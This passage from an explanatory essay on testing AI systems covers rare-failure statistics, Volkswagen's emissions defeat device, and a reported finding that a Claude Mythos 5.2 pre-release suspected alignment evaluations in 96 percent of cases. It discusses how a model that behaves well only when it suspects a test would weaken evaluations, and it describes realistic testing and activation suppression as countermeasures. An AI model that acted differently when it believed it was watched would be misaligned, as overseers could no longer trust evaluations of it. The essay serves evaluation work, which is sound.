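The same problem could affect the hiring table, because its second row depends on knowing who could do the job. If that information comes from managers who underrate women, a tool that reproduces their judgement will appear to have equal error rates.

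### Cases that nobody tried

Output tests can also miss rare failures. If a system fails with probability p, the chance that n randomly chosen cases contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 percent when p is close to 3/n. After 1,000 cases without a failure, a tester therefore can't confidently rule out a failure rate of 0.3 percent. At that rate, a service that handles 10 million requests a day would fail 30,000 times a day.

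This calculation assumes that the test cases resemble the cases the system will handle in use. Often they don't. The hiring models, for example, looked fair until their prompts described a real company. A fixed set of questions also becomes less informative if developers use it to improve the model, which is a risk with the question banks in China's standard. And a result applies only to the version tested, so someone has to repeat the test if the developer retrains the model or changes its instructions.

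Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their emissions tests because the company had programmed them to detect a test and turn the pollution controls fully on. The software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves in a laboratory. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The regulators had chosen a sensible target and measured it correctly, but their tests did not show how the cars behaved in normal driving.

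### Models that suspect a test

A language model may recognise a test without anyone programming it to do so. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reports testing a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such evaluations test whether a model acts against the intentions of the people it works for.

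This does not show that the model was hiding anything. A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and it can suspect a test without changing what it does. A shop assistant who wonders whether a customer is an inspector may be just as polite to everyone else. Scenarios in alignment evaluations can also be contrived, so some suspicion may be good judgement.

When a model suspects that it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. In an invented example, a tester thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test but misbehaves in a fifth of cases when it doesn't. If such a model suspected nothing, its chance of getting through 100 cases without misbehaving would be 0.8¹⁰⁰, or practically zero, so a clean result would rule this possibility out. If it suspected a test in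 96 of the 100 cases, only the other four could reveal the problem, and its chance of a clean result would be 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. A clean result would then lower the tester's estimate only from 10 percent to about 4 percent.

Interpreting the 96 percent also requires knowing how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If it is almost as suspicious with real customers, suspicion can't make its behaviour in the test much different from its behaviour in use. If it is rarely suspicious with them, the test examined it in an unusual state. Suspicion could also make a model behave worse in the test than in use, for instance if it deletes files because it thinks they are fake. So the figure mainly adds uncertainty about how the model behaves in use. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which the company says makes its real-world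 behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

None of this applies to most lending models, which receive a row of numbers and cannot consider why they received it. A lender that had seen a test in advance could still tune such a model to pass it.

### More realistic tests

Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions by attaching portable equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Testers of AI systems can similarly use real conversations, with users' details removed, or run the model inside the product customers will use, with its normal instructions and tools. Both methods give the model fewer signs that it is being tested and cover more of the situations it will meet.

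Realistic tests are hardest to build for serious harms, where realism matters most. Ordinary conversations seldom give a model an opportunity to do serious harm, and a tester can't responsibly give it control of a real bank. The tester has to build a fake one, and a more capable model may detect smaller flaws in it. The model may still detect signs of a test after its outputs stop mentioning them.

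Monitoring after release doesn't require an imitation of real use, because it covers the cases that actually occur. With millions of cases, it can reveal failures too rare to appear in a test. Meta's system, for example, measures each ad's audience while the ad is running and can correct a skew within hours. But monitoring detects harm only after it has begun, which may be acceptable for a skewed ad but not for help with a weapon. It also needs the same labels and standards as a test before release.

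Testers can also use a model's activations to check whether its good behaviour depends on recognising that it is being tested. They find a direction in the activations that separates prompts that look like tests from prompts that look real, then suppress it and run the test again. Karvonen and Marks used a similar method to neutralise race and gender. If the model now behaves worse, its earlier result depended partly on recognising the test. Anthropic tried a version of this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and reported in the model's system card that some kinds of misbehaviour became moderately more common.

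The comparison needs a control, because disturbing a model's activations can make it behave worse for unrelated reasons. Testers can suppress random directions by the same amount and check whether the effect is smaller. This method has the same limits as the hiring study. Suspicion may remain in a form that the procedure missed, and outside testers can't run these tests on a closed model unless its developer cooperates.
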